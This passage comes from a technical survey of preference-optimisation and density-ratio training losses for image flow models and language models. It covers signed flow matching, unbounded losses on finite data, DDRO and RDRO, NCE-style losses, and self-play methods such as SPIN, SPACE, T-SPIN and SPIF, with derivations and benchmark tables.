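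*FlowCPO* (2026) tests negative weights on a flow model for images. A DPO-like term with a coefficient of −1, which repels the model from rejected samples, made every metric much worse than training on preferred samples only. Training diverged at −10, but it also diverged at +10, where the term attracts the model to rejected samples. The divergence at −10 may therefore be due as much to the coefficient's size as to its sign.

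### Why the two error terms do not cancel

One might expect the +1 and −1 to balance out. If both errors were measured at the same input, the squared terms would indeed cancel, leaving

$$\|v-u_w\|^2 - \|v-u_l\|^2 = -2\,v\cdot(u_w-u_l) + \text{const},$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the targets for the preferred and rejected image. This is the row of the table with weight −1. It has no minimum either, but at least the slope is constant.

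The network usually receives different inputs for the two images. The loss in *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) adds separately drawn noise to each image. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both to reduce the variance of the estimate, but the inputs still differ because the images do. The network therefore makes two predictions, and a flexible model can fit the preferred image at its input while sending the prediction at the other input to infinity.

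How separate the two predictions are depends on the noise level. When the inputs are almost all noise, they are nearly identical, so the network can hardly distinguish them. If the network predicts the noise and the noise is shared, the targets are also the same, and the two loss terms nearly cancel. At low noise, the inputs are as far apart as the images, so the model can most easily raise the error on the rejected image alone.

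Even then, a higher error doesn't guarantee a less likely image. *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (Han, Sun and Lin, 2026) derives the exact gap between an image's negative log-likelihood and its flow-matching error. A difference of errors equals the true log-ratio only if the gaps for the two models cancel, and in general they don't. For example, suppose a flow produces a round two-dimensional Gaussian. Adding a rotation about the centre raises the average squared error but doesn't change the distribution.

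Error differences can be a useful training signal and still be a very poor measure of how much less likely an image has become. In a 32-dimensional experiment, Han and colleagues trained a model with error differences in place of log-ratios. It reached a reward of 0.91, but its estimated log-ratios were off by about 1,383 on average. In one dimension, the reward was 0.995 and the estimates were off by 7.9 on average.

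### The saddle point can still generate good samples

Although minimising the signed loss doesn't lead to the velocity $n/m$, that velocity is meaningful. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, start from a distribution $\pi^+$ to promote and a distribution $\pi^-$ to suppress, and combine them into

$$\pi^{\text{sign}} = (1+\alpha)\,\pi^+ - \alpha\,\pi^-, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

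This adds up to one, but it is negative wherever $\pi^-$ dominates, so we cannot sample from it. We can still compute the velocity that would carry noise to this target by dividing the signed flow of probability at each point by the signed density there. This gives the same ratio $n/m$, where $m$ is proportional to the signed density divided by the ordinary one.

Generation starts from pure noise, where the two distributions are identical, so the signed density equals the noise density and is positive everywhere. Regions of negative density appear later. At their boundaries the density is zero but the flow of probability is not, and for Gaussian noise the flow points towards the positive side. The velocity is the flow divided by the density, so close to a boundary it is very large and points away from the boundary. Liao, Su and colleagues prove that almost every path therefore stays in the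 positive region, under regularity assumptions (for example, that paths don't run into points where the density and its slope are both zero).

The two-image toy model has weights +1 and −0.5, which correspond to $\alpha = 1$, so its target is $2\pi^+ - \pi^-$. A path that starts at $z = 0$ has an initial velocity of 3, the minimum from the table. Halfway through, it has reached 0.83, whereas an ordinary flow towards the image at 1 would have reached 0.5. At that moment the density is zero at −0.17, but no path is below about 0.48. Liao, Su and colleagues call the gap between the negative region and the lowest path the buffer region. Its positive mass exactly balances the negative mass, so the part that paths can reach has a total mass of one and is an ordinary probability distribution.

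All this requires the weights to have a positive average. With advantages, or with the weights +1 and −1 of the DPO surrogate, $m$ is zero at every input when generation starts, so $n/m$ is undefined. Liao, Xu and colleagues note that the interpretation applies in these cases only after adding a positive constant to every weight.

Training fails where sampling works because its inputs include noisy versions of the bad images, where $m$ is negative and gradient descent drives the prediction to infinity. A sampler with the exact velocity never visits those inputs. But the same network also makes the predictions at the inputs the sampler does visit, so the divergence can make those predictions wrong too.

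### Getting the velocity without the signed loss

Liao, Su and colleagues avoid the signed loss by obtaining separate velocities $v^+$ and $v^-$, either from two models or from one model with two prompts, and combining them when generating:

$$v = v^+ + \frac{\alpha r}{(1+\alpha) - \alpha r}\,(v^+ - v^-), \qquad r = \frac{\pi^-}{\pi^+}.$$

Here $r$ is the density ratio at the current noisy input, which the method estimates with a classifier or tracks along the path. With $\alpha = 1$, the factor in front of $(v^+ - v^-)$ is 1 when $r = 1$, 3 when $r = 1.5$, 19 when $r = 1.9$, and infinite at $r = 2$. Since a sampler takes steps of finite size and could land very close to $r = 2$, the method sets a minimum for the denominator and optionally caps the factor. The proof covers only the exact velocity, so a sampler with these approximations has no strict guarantee.

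The method still worked fairly well in their tests. Adversarial prompts designed to make an image model produce nudity succeeded 6.3% of the time with it, down from 15.2%, and image quality on ordinary prompts was similar.

Liao, Xu and colleagues describe another method, which uses the original weights. It trains two networks by ordinary regression, one to learn $n$ from the target $w\,u$ and the other to learn $m$ from the target $w$. Because the minus signs are in the targets rather than in front of the errors, both losses are non-negative and have minima. Sampling uses the ratio of the two outputs.

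In the one-input example with weights +1 and −2, the targets for $n$ are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, and the targets for $m$ are 1 and −2, which average −0.5. The ratio $n/m$ is −3, the point that gradient descent on the signed loss moves away from. If the negative weight is −0.5 instead of −2, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the ratio is 3.

This removes the unbounded loss but not the singularity. If the true $m$ is 0.25 and the network is off by 0.01, the velocity changes by about 4%. If the true $m$ is 0.02, the same error can double the velocity, and if $m$ is 0.005, it can reverse the direction. For their own method, Liao, Xu and colleagues keep the signed loss and limit how far the velocity can drift from a reference model.

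## Why can a sound density-ratio objective run away on finite data?

Signed regression can lack a minimum even with unlimited data. Losses for estimating a density ratio do have a minimum with unlimited data, at the true ratio, but many of them can fall without limit when averaged over a finite set of samples. Some newer methods for training language models on good and bad responses use these losses and inherit this problem.

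### Estimating a ratio from two sets of samples

Suppose we have samples from two distributions with densities $q$ and $p$, and we want to estimate the ratio $r^*(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. For example, if $q$ describes normal items and $p$ describes a mixed collection, items with a low ratio are probably outliers. Estimating the two densities separately is hard for complicated data like images, so researchers often train a network $r(x)$ to output the ratio directly.

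The loss usually comes from a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $f$, the divergence between the true ratio and the estimate is

$$B_f(r^* \,\|\, r) = f(r^*) - f(r) - f'(r)\,(r^* - r).$$

This is the height of the curve $f$ at $r^*$ above its tangent line at $r$. It is zero when the estimate is correct and positive otherwise.

We don't know $r^*$, but we can still minimise the average of this divergence over $p$. Apart from a constant, $r^*$ appears only in the product $r^* f'(r)$, and averaging that product over $p$ is the same as averaging $f'(r)$ over $q$. What remains is

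$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[r f'(r) - f(r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[f'(r)\big],$$

and we can estimate both averages from samples. Choosing $f(t) = \tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ gives the least-squares loss, up to a constant:

$$L(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[r^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[r] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(r-r^*)^2\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(r^*)^2\big].$$

The expression on the right is lowest at $r = r^*$. But in practice we estimate the averages in the middle expression from samples. The squared term then holds the ratio down only at the samples from $p$, while the linear term pushes it up only at the samples from $q$. If the two sets share no points, a flexible enough network can output zero on the samples from $p$ and ever larger values on the samples from $q$, so the loss goes to minus infinity.

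Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both uniform between 0 and 1, so the true ratio is 1 everywhere. We have two samples from $q$, at 0.2 and 0.7, and two from $p$, at 0.4 and 0.9. We compare the true ratio with models that output zero except for a spike of width 0.001 around each sample from $q$.

| Model | Loss on the true distributions | Loss on the four samples |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 everywhere | −0.5 | −0.5 |
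| Spikes of height 10 | 0.08 | −10 |
| Spikes of height 100 | 9.8 | −100 |
| Spikes of height 1,000 | 998 | −1,000 |

With enough samples from $p$, some would land inside the spikes and raise the loss. With two, none do.

### Train-loss hacking

Kato and Teshima (2021), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this train-loss hacking. They think earlier work rarely discussed it because researchers used simple models, such as weighted sums of fixed functions. A simple model can't easily raise the ratio at one point without raising it nearby.

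Several standard losses have no lower bound on finite samples. One is the least-squares loss. Another is the loss based on the KL divergence, $\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log r]$, though it falls only logarithmically as the ratio grows. The logistic loss, which trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log(1+r)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1+1/r)].$$

The logistic loss can't fall below zero, but it approaches zero as the ratio goes to infinity on the samples from $q$ and to zero on those from $p$. The resulting estimate is as useless as one from an unbounded loss, so Kato and Teshima count this as train-loss hacking too. DPO has the same problem when all the labels on a pair agree.

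Kitazawa (2024), in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, tested a family of losses on 100 synthetic datasets. These losses are bounded below only when their parameter $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The training losses diverged to minus infinity with $\alpha$ at −2 and at 3, but converged at 0.5. The bounded loss did not give more accurate ratios, however. In a second experiment, as the two distributions moved further apart, its error rose in much the same way as that of the unbounded KL loss.

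### The non-negative correction

Kato and Teshima's remedy requires an upper bound on the true ratio. Suppose $r^*$ never exceeds $\bar R$, and choose a constant $C$ below $1/\bar R$. Then $p - Cq$ is never negative. The least-squares loss splits into two parts:

$$L(r) = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[r^2] - C\,\mathbb{E}_q[r^2]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\tfrac{C}{2}r^2 - r\Big].$$

The first part is half the integral of $r^2$ against $p - Cq$, so it can't be negative on the true distributions. Its estimate from finite samples can be negative, which suggests that the network has fitted the two sets of samples separately. The correction replaces the estimate with zero whenever it is negative. The second part is lowest at $r = 1/C$, so the corrected loss never falls below $-1/(2C)$.

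With $C = 0.5$ in the four-sample example, spikes of height 100 have a loss of +2,400 instead of −100. Even with this correction, the correct model doesn't have the lowest loss. Its loss is −0.5, while a model that outputs 2 on the samples from $q$ and 0 on those from $p$ has a loss of −1. The correction limits how large the ratio can get, but reducing the remaining error depends on having enough data for the network's flexibility. Kato and Teshima prove that, for networks with bounded weights, the excess error shrinks as the number of samples grows. They also recommend taking a training step that raises the first part of the loss when it turns negative, although they got similar results without this.

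They tested the correction on two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, with 1,000 samples from each. The table gives the mean squared error over 50 trials. I read the corrected network's setting of 2 as the assumed upper bound $1/C$, since $C$ itself must be below 1.

| Dimensions | Kernel model | Network, uncorrected | Network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
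| 20 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 |

The true ratio in this test has no upper bound and exceeds 2 on about 12% of the denominator distribution, so the correction helps even when its assumption is false. However, a model that always outputs 1 would have an average squared error of about 1.72 over that distribution. In 50 or 100 dimensions, the corrected network avoids severe failure but seems to learn little about the ratio.

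The correction did better at finding outliers in images. Kato and Teshima treated one class of a dataset as normal and the other nine as outliers, then measured how well the estimated ratio separated them, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the correction raised the score from 0.745 to 0.934 with aeroplanes as the normal class and from 0.745 to 0.820 with cats. On handwritten digits, the uncorrected network already scored above 0.99, and the correction made no useful difference.

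Capping the network's output does not work as well. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, a model with the ratio capped at 3 did worse than the corrected ones. A capped model can still output the maximum on every sample from $q$ and zero on every sample from $p$. Bounding one term of the loss can fail in the same way, as with the logistic loss.

### The same problem with preference pairs

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) derives preference losses from Bregman divergences. The ratio to estimate is the probability that people prefer $y_l$ to $y_w$, divided by the probability that they prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The model's estimate is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the scaled margin. The logistic choice of $f$ gives DPO, the KL choice gives the loss $e^{-t} - t$, and least squares gives $e^{-2t} - 2e^{t}$.

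If annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, the KL and least-squares losses have the same best margin as DPO, $t = \ln 4$. But if the pair has only one label, neither loss has a lower bound. At $t = 5$, the KL loss is −5 and the least-squares loss is −297. For large $t$, the KL loss is close to the linear loss $-t$, while the least-squares loss has a gradient that keeps growing even after the model has separated the pair.

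Even so, an unbounded loss doesn't always ruin a model. When Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on conversations, these losses did no worse than DPO. The models trained with DPO and the KL loss each won 48.5% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, and the model trained with least squares won 50.5%. The best of their losses reached 57.0%, and it too is unbounded below for positive values of its parameter. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons, so the smaller differences mean little.

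In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the same family of losses to safety training, adding a safety term to the ratio for unsafe responses. They choose a loss whose gradient weight keeps growing on pairs the model ranks badly, where DPO's weight levels off. According to its formula, the weight also grows on pairs the model already separates well. They found that a large safety term made the gradients explode or vanish, so they keep it moderate. They also swap the labels when only the preferred response is unsafe, and drop pairs in which both are unsafe.

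### Learning from unpaired responses

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use density ratios to learn from individual responses labelled good or bad. Their method, DDRO, tries to make the model reproduce $\pi^+$, the distribution of good responses to each prompt. It doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model or any other model of preferences. It does assume that the reference model is a mixture of good and bad responses in fixed proportions:

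$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \tau\,\pi^+ + (1-\tau)\,\pi^-.$$

This would be true if the reference model wrote all the responses and the same fraction $\tau$ were good for every prompt. Under this assumption, a model $\pi_\theta$ that stands in for $\pi^+$ also implies an estimate of the ratio $\pi^-/\pi^+$:

$$g_\theta = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \tau\right).$$

DDRO fits this estimate with the logistic loss,

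$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta)\big].$$

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that minimising this loss is consistent, meaning that the trained model converges to $\pi^+$ as the amount of data grows, provided that the model family contains $\pi^+$ and the estimated ratios stay within a bounded interval. In preliminary experiments, however, they saw sudden spikes in the gradient.

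The case $\tau = \tfrac12$ suggests why. Let $k = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be how many times more likely a response has become. The loss on a bad response is then $\log\frac{2}{2-k}$, which goes to infinity as $k$ approaches 2 and is undefined beyond that. Its slope with respect to $\log k$ rises from 1 at $k = 1$ to 19 at $k = 1.9$. A 100-token response reaches $k = 2$ once its tokens have become 0.7% more likely on average, which could easily happen by accident.

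To suppress the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki apply the log-sigmoid function to each sample's loss. The table shows the result for $\tau = \tfrac12$, along with the losses of a later method, RDRO.

| Method | Loss on a good response | Loss on a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| DDRO, original | log(2/k) | log(2/(2 − k)) |
| DDRO with log-sigmoid | −log(1 + k/2) | −log(2 − k/2) |
| RDRO | 1.5 log(1 + k) − log k | 0.5 log(1 + k) |

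The slope on a bad response now approaches 1 instead of infinity as $k$ approaches 2. But the loss on a good response still falls as $k$ grows, and it stops falling only because probabilities can't exceed one. Its slope also gets steeper as the response becomes more likely.

The log-sigmoid also moves the minimum. With unlimited data and no KL penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives $2\pi^+ - \pi^-$ instead of $\pi^+$, as long as that value lies between 0 and $2\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every response. Suppose good responses are A 60% of the time and B 40%, while bad responses are A 40% of the time and B 60%. The original loss is lowest when the model produces A 60% of the time, but the modified loss is lowest at 80%. This target is the signed density from *Signed Rectified Flow* with $\alpha = 1$. It may well be a useful exaggeration of the good responses, but the consistency theorem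 doesn't cover it.

Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B for one pass through the data. On UltraFeedback Binarized, a paired dataset, DPO used the pairs and DDRO the same responses without the pairing. DDRO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's (66.1% against 57.9% for the smallest model), and the two methods scored similarly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On an unpaired dataset, DDRO scored 14 to 15 points below KTO, an established method for unpaired labels, on AlpacaEval but higher than KTO on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

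### A ratio with an upper bound

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the mixture assumption but estimate a different ratio. DDRO's ratio $\pi^-/\pi^+$ can be infinite, because some bad responses would never appear among the good ones. Relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO) instead uses

$$\frac{\pi^+}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \frac{\pi^+}{\tau\,\pi^+ + (1-\tau)\,\pi^-} \le \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

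The model's estimate of this ratio is simply $k$. Writing $T = \log k$ for the log-ratio, the logistic loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\big[(1+\tau)\log(1+e^T) - T\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^-}\big[(1-\tau)\log(1+e^T)\big].$$

The loss on a good response reaches its minimum at $k = 1/\tau$, and beyond that point training lowers the response's probability. The loss on a bad response approaches zero as its probability vanishes, and so does its gradient weight. No sample's weight can exceed 1 in absolute value. On finite data, a flexible enough model would still make every good response in the dataset exactly $1/\tau$ times as likely as under the reference model and push the probability of every bad one to zero, whatever the true ratios are. But for $\tau = \tfrac12$, the log-probabilities of the good responses move by only 0.69 nats.

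Takahashi and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent without further modification. Their error bound is also much tighter than DDRO's, which contains $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the smallest probability of any possible good response. If $m = 10^{-30}$, that factor is $10^{60}$. RDRO's bound has $1/\tau$ instead. However, both theorems measure error by squared differences between probabilities. If a good long response has a true probability of $10^{-30}$, a model that never produces it has a squared error of only $10^{-60}$ on it, so the measured error can be small even when the model is badly wrong about long responses.

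The comparison uses two datasets: UF-G, where each prompt has only good or only bad responses, and MIX-14K, where each prompt has one good and one bad response. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Base model | DDRO, UF-G | RDRO, UF-G | DDRO, MIX-14K | RDRO, MIX-14K | DPO, paired MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
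| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO beats DDRO by a statistically significant margin for the two Llama models on UF-G, and the two methods are about equal on MIX-14K. DPO is clearly better on the Qwen models and worse on the Llama models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UF-G scored 70.1% with RDRO, 61.5% with DDRO and 19.0% with KTO.

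During training on UF-G, DDRO had small gradients but moved the log-ratios of both good and bad responses far from zero. RDRO had larger gradients but changed the log-ratios less. This fits the formulas, since only RDRO lowers the probability of a good response when it becomes too likely. Takahashi and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so their networks had little chance to memorise individual responses. The experiments therefore hardly test the conditions under which train-loss hacking is worst.

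## What do non-negative contrastive losses change during training?

A contrastive loss trains a model to separate positive samples from negative ones. DPO's loss and the logistic loss for density ratios are both examples. Both stay above zero, but they differ in how large a gradient they give each sample and in whether that gradient ever reaches zero.

### One shared weight or two separate ones

The implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, $r_w$ and $r_l$, are $\beta$ times the responses' log-ratios. DPO pushes the two rewards apart with one shared weight, $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$, which depends only on the gap between them.

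Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) is an older method that classifies each sample separately. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, describe it as learning the difference between the data and some reference samples, the "noise". With equal numbers of both, and implicit rewards as the classifier's scores, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l).$$

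The weight on the preferred response is now $\sigma(-r_w)$, and the weight on the rejected one is $\sigma(r_l)$.

| $r_w$ | $r_l$ | Pairwise weight on both | Separate weight, preferred | Separate weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| −3 | −8 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.0003 |

The last row shows the main difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response's log-probability is 30 nats below its value under the reference model, which makes the response about $10^{13}$ times less likely. The pairwise loss barely corrects this, because the rejected response has fallen further. The separate loss raises the preferred response's probability with an almost maximal gradient and has almost no effect on the rejected response.

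### Why overlap matters

Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the samples at some point are positive and the rest are negative. The best score there is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, as it is when annotators disagree about a pair, and it is finite unless every sample at that point has the same label. Gutmann and colleagues explain that with unlimited data this score is the log of the density ratio. It is therefore finite wherever the positive and negative distributions both have some density.

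In a preference dataset, where almost every long response appears only once, any overlap has to come from the network treating similar responses alike.

A small overlap between positive and negative samples may not help much in practice. If one sample in 1,000 is negative, the best score is 6.9 and the average loss there is 0.0079. At a score of 10 the loss is 0.0100, so a large error in the ratio barely increases the loss. Gutmann and colleagues show that the loss flattens in the same way when the noise distribution becomes much wider than the data distribution. As a remedy, they describe estimating a chain of ratios between intermediate distributions, each close to the next. They also describe fitting a model, using its samples as the new noise, and repeating, so that the classifier keeps learning from the model's remaining errors.

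### Several candidates at once

InfoNCE extends the pairwise loss to $K$ candidates, where candidate 1 is the positive and the rest are negatives. It turns their scores $r_j$ into shares $s_j = e^{r_j}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$ and minimises $-\log s_1$. The gradient pushes the positive's score up with weight $1 - s_1$ and each negative's score down with weight $s_j$.

When one negative's score rises, the weights of the other negatives therefore fall. If one positive and three negatives all have a score of 0, the positive has a weight of 0.75 and each negative has a weight of 0.25. If one negative's score then rises to 2, its weight becomes 0.71 and the other two negatives drop to 0.10 each, so training concentrates on the negative with the highest current score.

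Adding the same number to every score changes nothing. InfoNCE shares this blind spot with DPO, which is the case of two candidates.

| Loss | Lower bound | What can still diverge | When the optimum is finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | 0 | The margin; both rewards can also fall together | The labels on a pair disagree (this fixes only the margin) |
| Separate logistic (NCE) | 0 | Each reward, in the direction of its label | The same point carries both labels (this fixes the reward itself) |
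| Softmax (InfoNCE) | 0 | The gaps; all rewards can also fall together | Every candidate has some chance of being the positive (this fixes only the gaps) |

### A relative and an absolute loss compared

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method from each kind of loss. InfoNCA, the softmax version, uses numerical ratings to give each response a share of the positive label in proportion to $e^{\text{rating}/\alpha}$. If two responses have ratings of 8 and 6 and $\alpha = 1$, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is 2. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the shares become 1 and 0, and with two responses the loss becomes DPO's.

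NCA is the version with separate terms. For a preference pair its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The preferred response appears with both labels because the derivation treats both responses as samples from the reference model, and the preferred one also as a sample from the ideal model. The net upward weight on the preferred response is $1 - 1.5\,\sigma(r_w)$, which reaches zero at $r_w = \log 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training stops raising the preferred response once it is 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model, and raises it again if it falls below that level. The rejected response has only the negative label, so its reward can still go to minus infinity, though the weight pushing it down shrinks as the reward falls.

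Chen, He and colleagues found that preferred responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA, both with preference pairs and with ratings. They then trained two models on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and averaged each model's scores on eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks. The smaller model's average (7 billion parameters) rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA. The average for the larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA.

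Nearly three quarters of NCA's lead on the smaller model comes from two sets of simple maths word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. NCA's absolute loss has no clear advantage on general chat. After training on rated responses, InfoNCA scored 7.63 on the benchmark MT-bench and NCA scored 7.52, while DPO, trained on pairs from the same data, scored 7.34. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that staying close to the preferred responses matters more in maths and coding, where those responses are often the correct answer. That seems plausible, but the experiments do not isolate likelihood as the cause.

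### When the model supplies its own negatives

SPIN is a form of self-play that uses human responses as positives and the model's responses from the previous round as negatives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that its training signal disappears as the model improves. If the model's response is identical to the human one, the margin is zero for any parameters, so the loss is constant and every model minimizes it.

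This is true of identical responses, but two samples from the same distribution usually differ. Suppose humans and the model both write A half the time and B half the time. Half the pairs are then identical, and in the rest the human response is A as often as B. SPIN's average loss is 0.69 if A and B have equal rewards and 1.60 if their rewards differ by 5, so leaving the model as it is still gives a lower loss. With a linear loss, the average would be zero whatever the difference in rewards, so the argument holds for that loss.

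Finite data may be the bigger problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that the human response is sometimes no better than the model's. The label on such a pair is nearly arbitrary, but training still fits it. Classifying the responses separately doesn't remove this problem.

SPACE replaces SPIN's loss with the separate NCE loss, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For one generated response per human response, differentiating the loss shows that the net push on a response $y$ is proportional to

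$$\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y) - \pi(y)}{1 + \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

It vanishes when the model matches the human distribution. (The theorem in *SPACE* has $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in place of $\pi$ in the numerator. The two agree at the start of a round, but with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the push would not vanish at the optimum.)

Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 50,000 human responses for five rounds. With SPACE, its average score on ten benchmarks rose in every round, from 48.4 to 52.4. With SPIN, the average peaked at 49.3 in the third round and ended at 48.6. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, SPACE raised the score from 37.7 to 46.0, while SPIN lowered it to 34.7.

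In the first round, the implicit reward of human responses rose under SPACE but fell under SPIN, where the gap grew only because the reward of generated responses fell faster. Because this difference was already there in the first round, a vanishing gap can't explain it, but the separate weights can.

At the start of each round, the two methods update the model in the same direction. The model is then identical to its opponent, so all the weights are equal. The gradient terms from the model's own samples average to zero because its probabilities must add up to one, which leaves a scaled-down version of the ordinary supervised fine-tuning gradient. Gutmann and colleagues derive this link to maximum likelihood for contrastive learning in general. Any benefit from the negatives must therefore come from later steps in the round or from the particular samples drawn.

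Generating more negatives helped only briefly. With three negatives per human response, the average after the first round was 51.3 instead of 50.2, but by the third round both settings averaged 51.8. The extra negatives more than doubled the training time.

### A third response

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keep the pairwise loss and add a response $y_0$ from the model as it was before the first round. With $y$ for the human response and $y'$ for the latest model's, the loss of their method, T-SPIN, is

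$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}\right) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi(y_0)}\right).$$

It has no reference model. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and equal probabilities for all three responses, it pushes $y$ up with weight 0.5, $y'$ down with weight 0.45 and $y_0$ down with weight 0.05. If $y$ and $y'$ become identical, the second term still provides a gradient. But both terms depend only on the gaps between responses, so the gaps can grow without limit and all three responses can become less likely together.

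Dropping the reference model fixes a different mismatch, between reward and probability. In SPIN's second round, the human response had a higher reward than the generated one but a lower probability in nearly half the samples. T-SPIN's loss compares the two responses' probabilities directly.

The table shows averages over ten benchmarks for Zephyr-7B, which scored 38.6 before training.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
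|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN without the third response | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| T-SPIN | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The third response accounts for 1.7 points of T-SPIN's final 2.9-point lead over SPIN. Without it, the average score still rose slightly in the later rounds, so the signal from the gap may have weakened but had not disappeared. More than half of T-SPIN's gain comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its score there rose from 2.8 to 31.1.

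### Self-play as imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues treat self-play as a game in which one player looks for a reward that separates human from model responses and the other changes the model to close the gap in average reward. If the loss is linear and rewards must stay between $-R$ and $R$, the best reward is $R$ for every response that humans write more often than the model does, and $-R$ for the others. The gap is then $2R$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For example, if humans write A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model does the reverse, the distance is 0.2 and the gap is $0.4R$. SPIN's linear version is unbounded because SPIN sets no limit $R$.

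With the logistic loss, and unlimited data, one round of SPIN leads to

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating this brings the model closer to the human distribution in KL divergence if $\beta$ is at least 1. In the example, $\beta = 2$ moves A from 40% to 50%, $\beta = 1$ moves it to 60%, and $\beta = 0.1$ moves it to 99.95%, far past the target. A small $\beta$ could therefore make SPIN unstable even with perfect data, and part of SPACE's advantage may come from fixing $\beta$ at 1.

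Their own method, SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with squared errors. It pulls the implicit reward of human responses towards $1/c$ and that of generated ones towards $-1/c$. The best reward is

$$\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{human}} - \pi_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{human}} + \pi_{\text{old}}},$$

which stays between $-1/c$ and $1/c$ even where the two distributions do not overlap at all.

In practice the targets seem to matter less than this suggests. With the paper's listed values of $c = 2$ and $\beta = 0.001$, a reward of 0.5 means a log-ratio of 500 nats, but a 256-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half can gain at most 177 nats. SPIF also penalises the squared log-ratio, and in the loss as printed this penalty moves the optimum for a human response to about 1 nat. But removing the penalty lowered Qwen3-4B's average score only from 66.7 to 66.0, so the short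 training runs probably also limited the drift.

| Average of four benchmarks after three rounds | Before | Supervised | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
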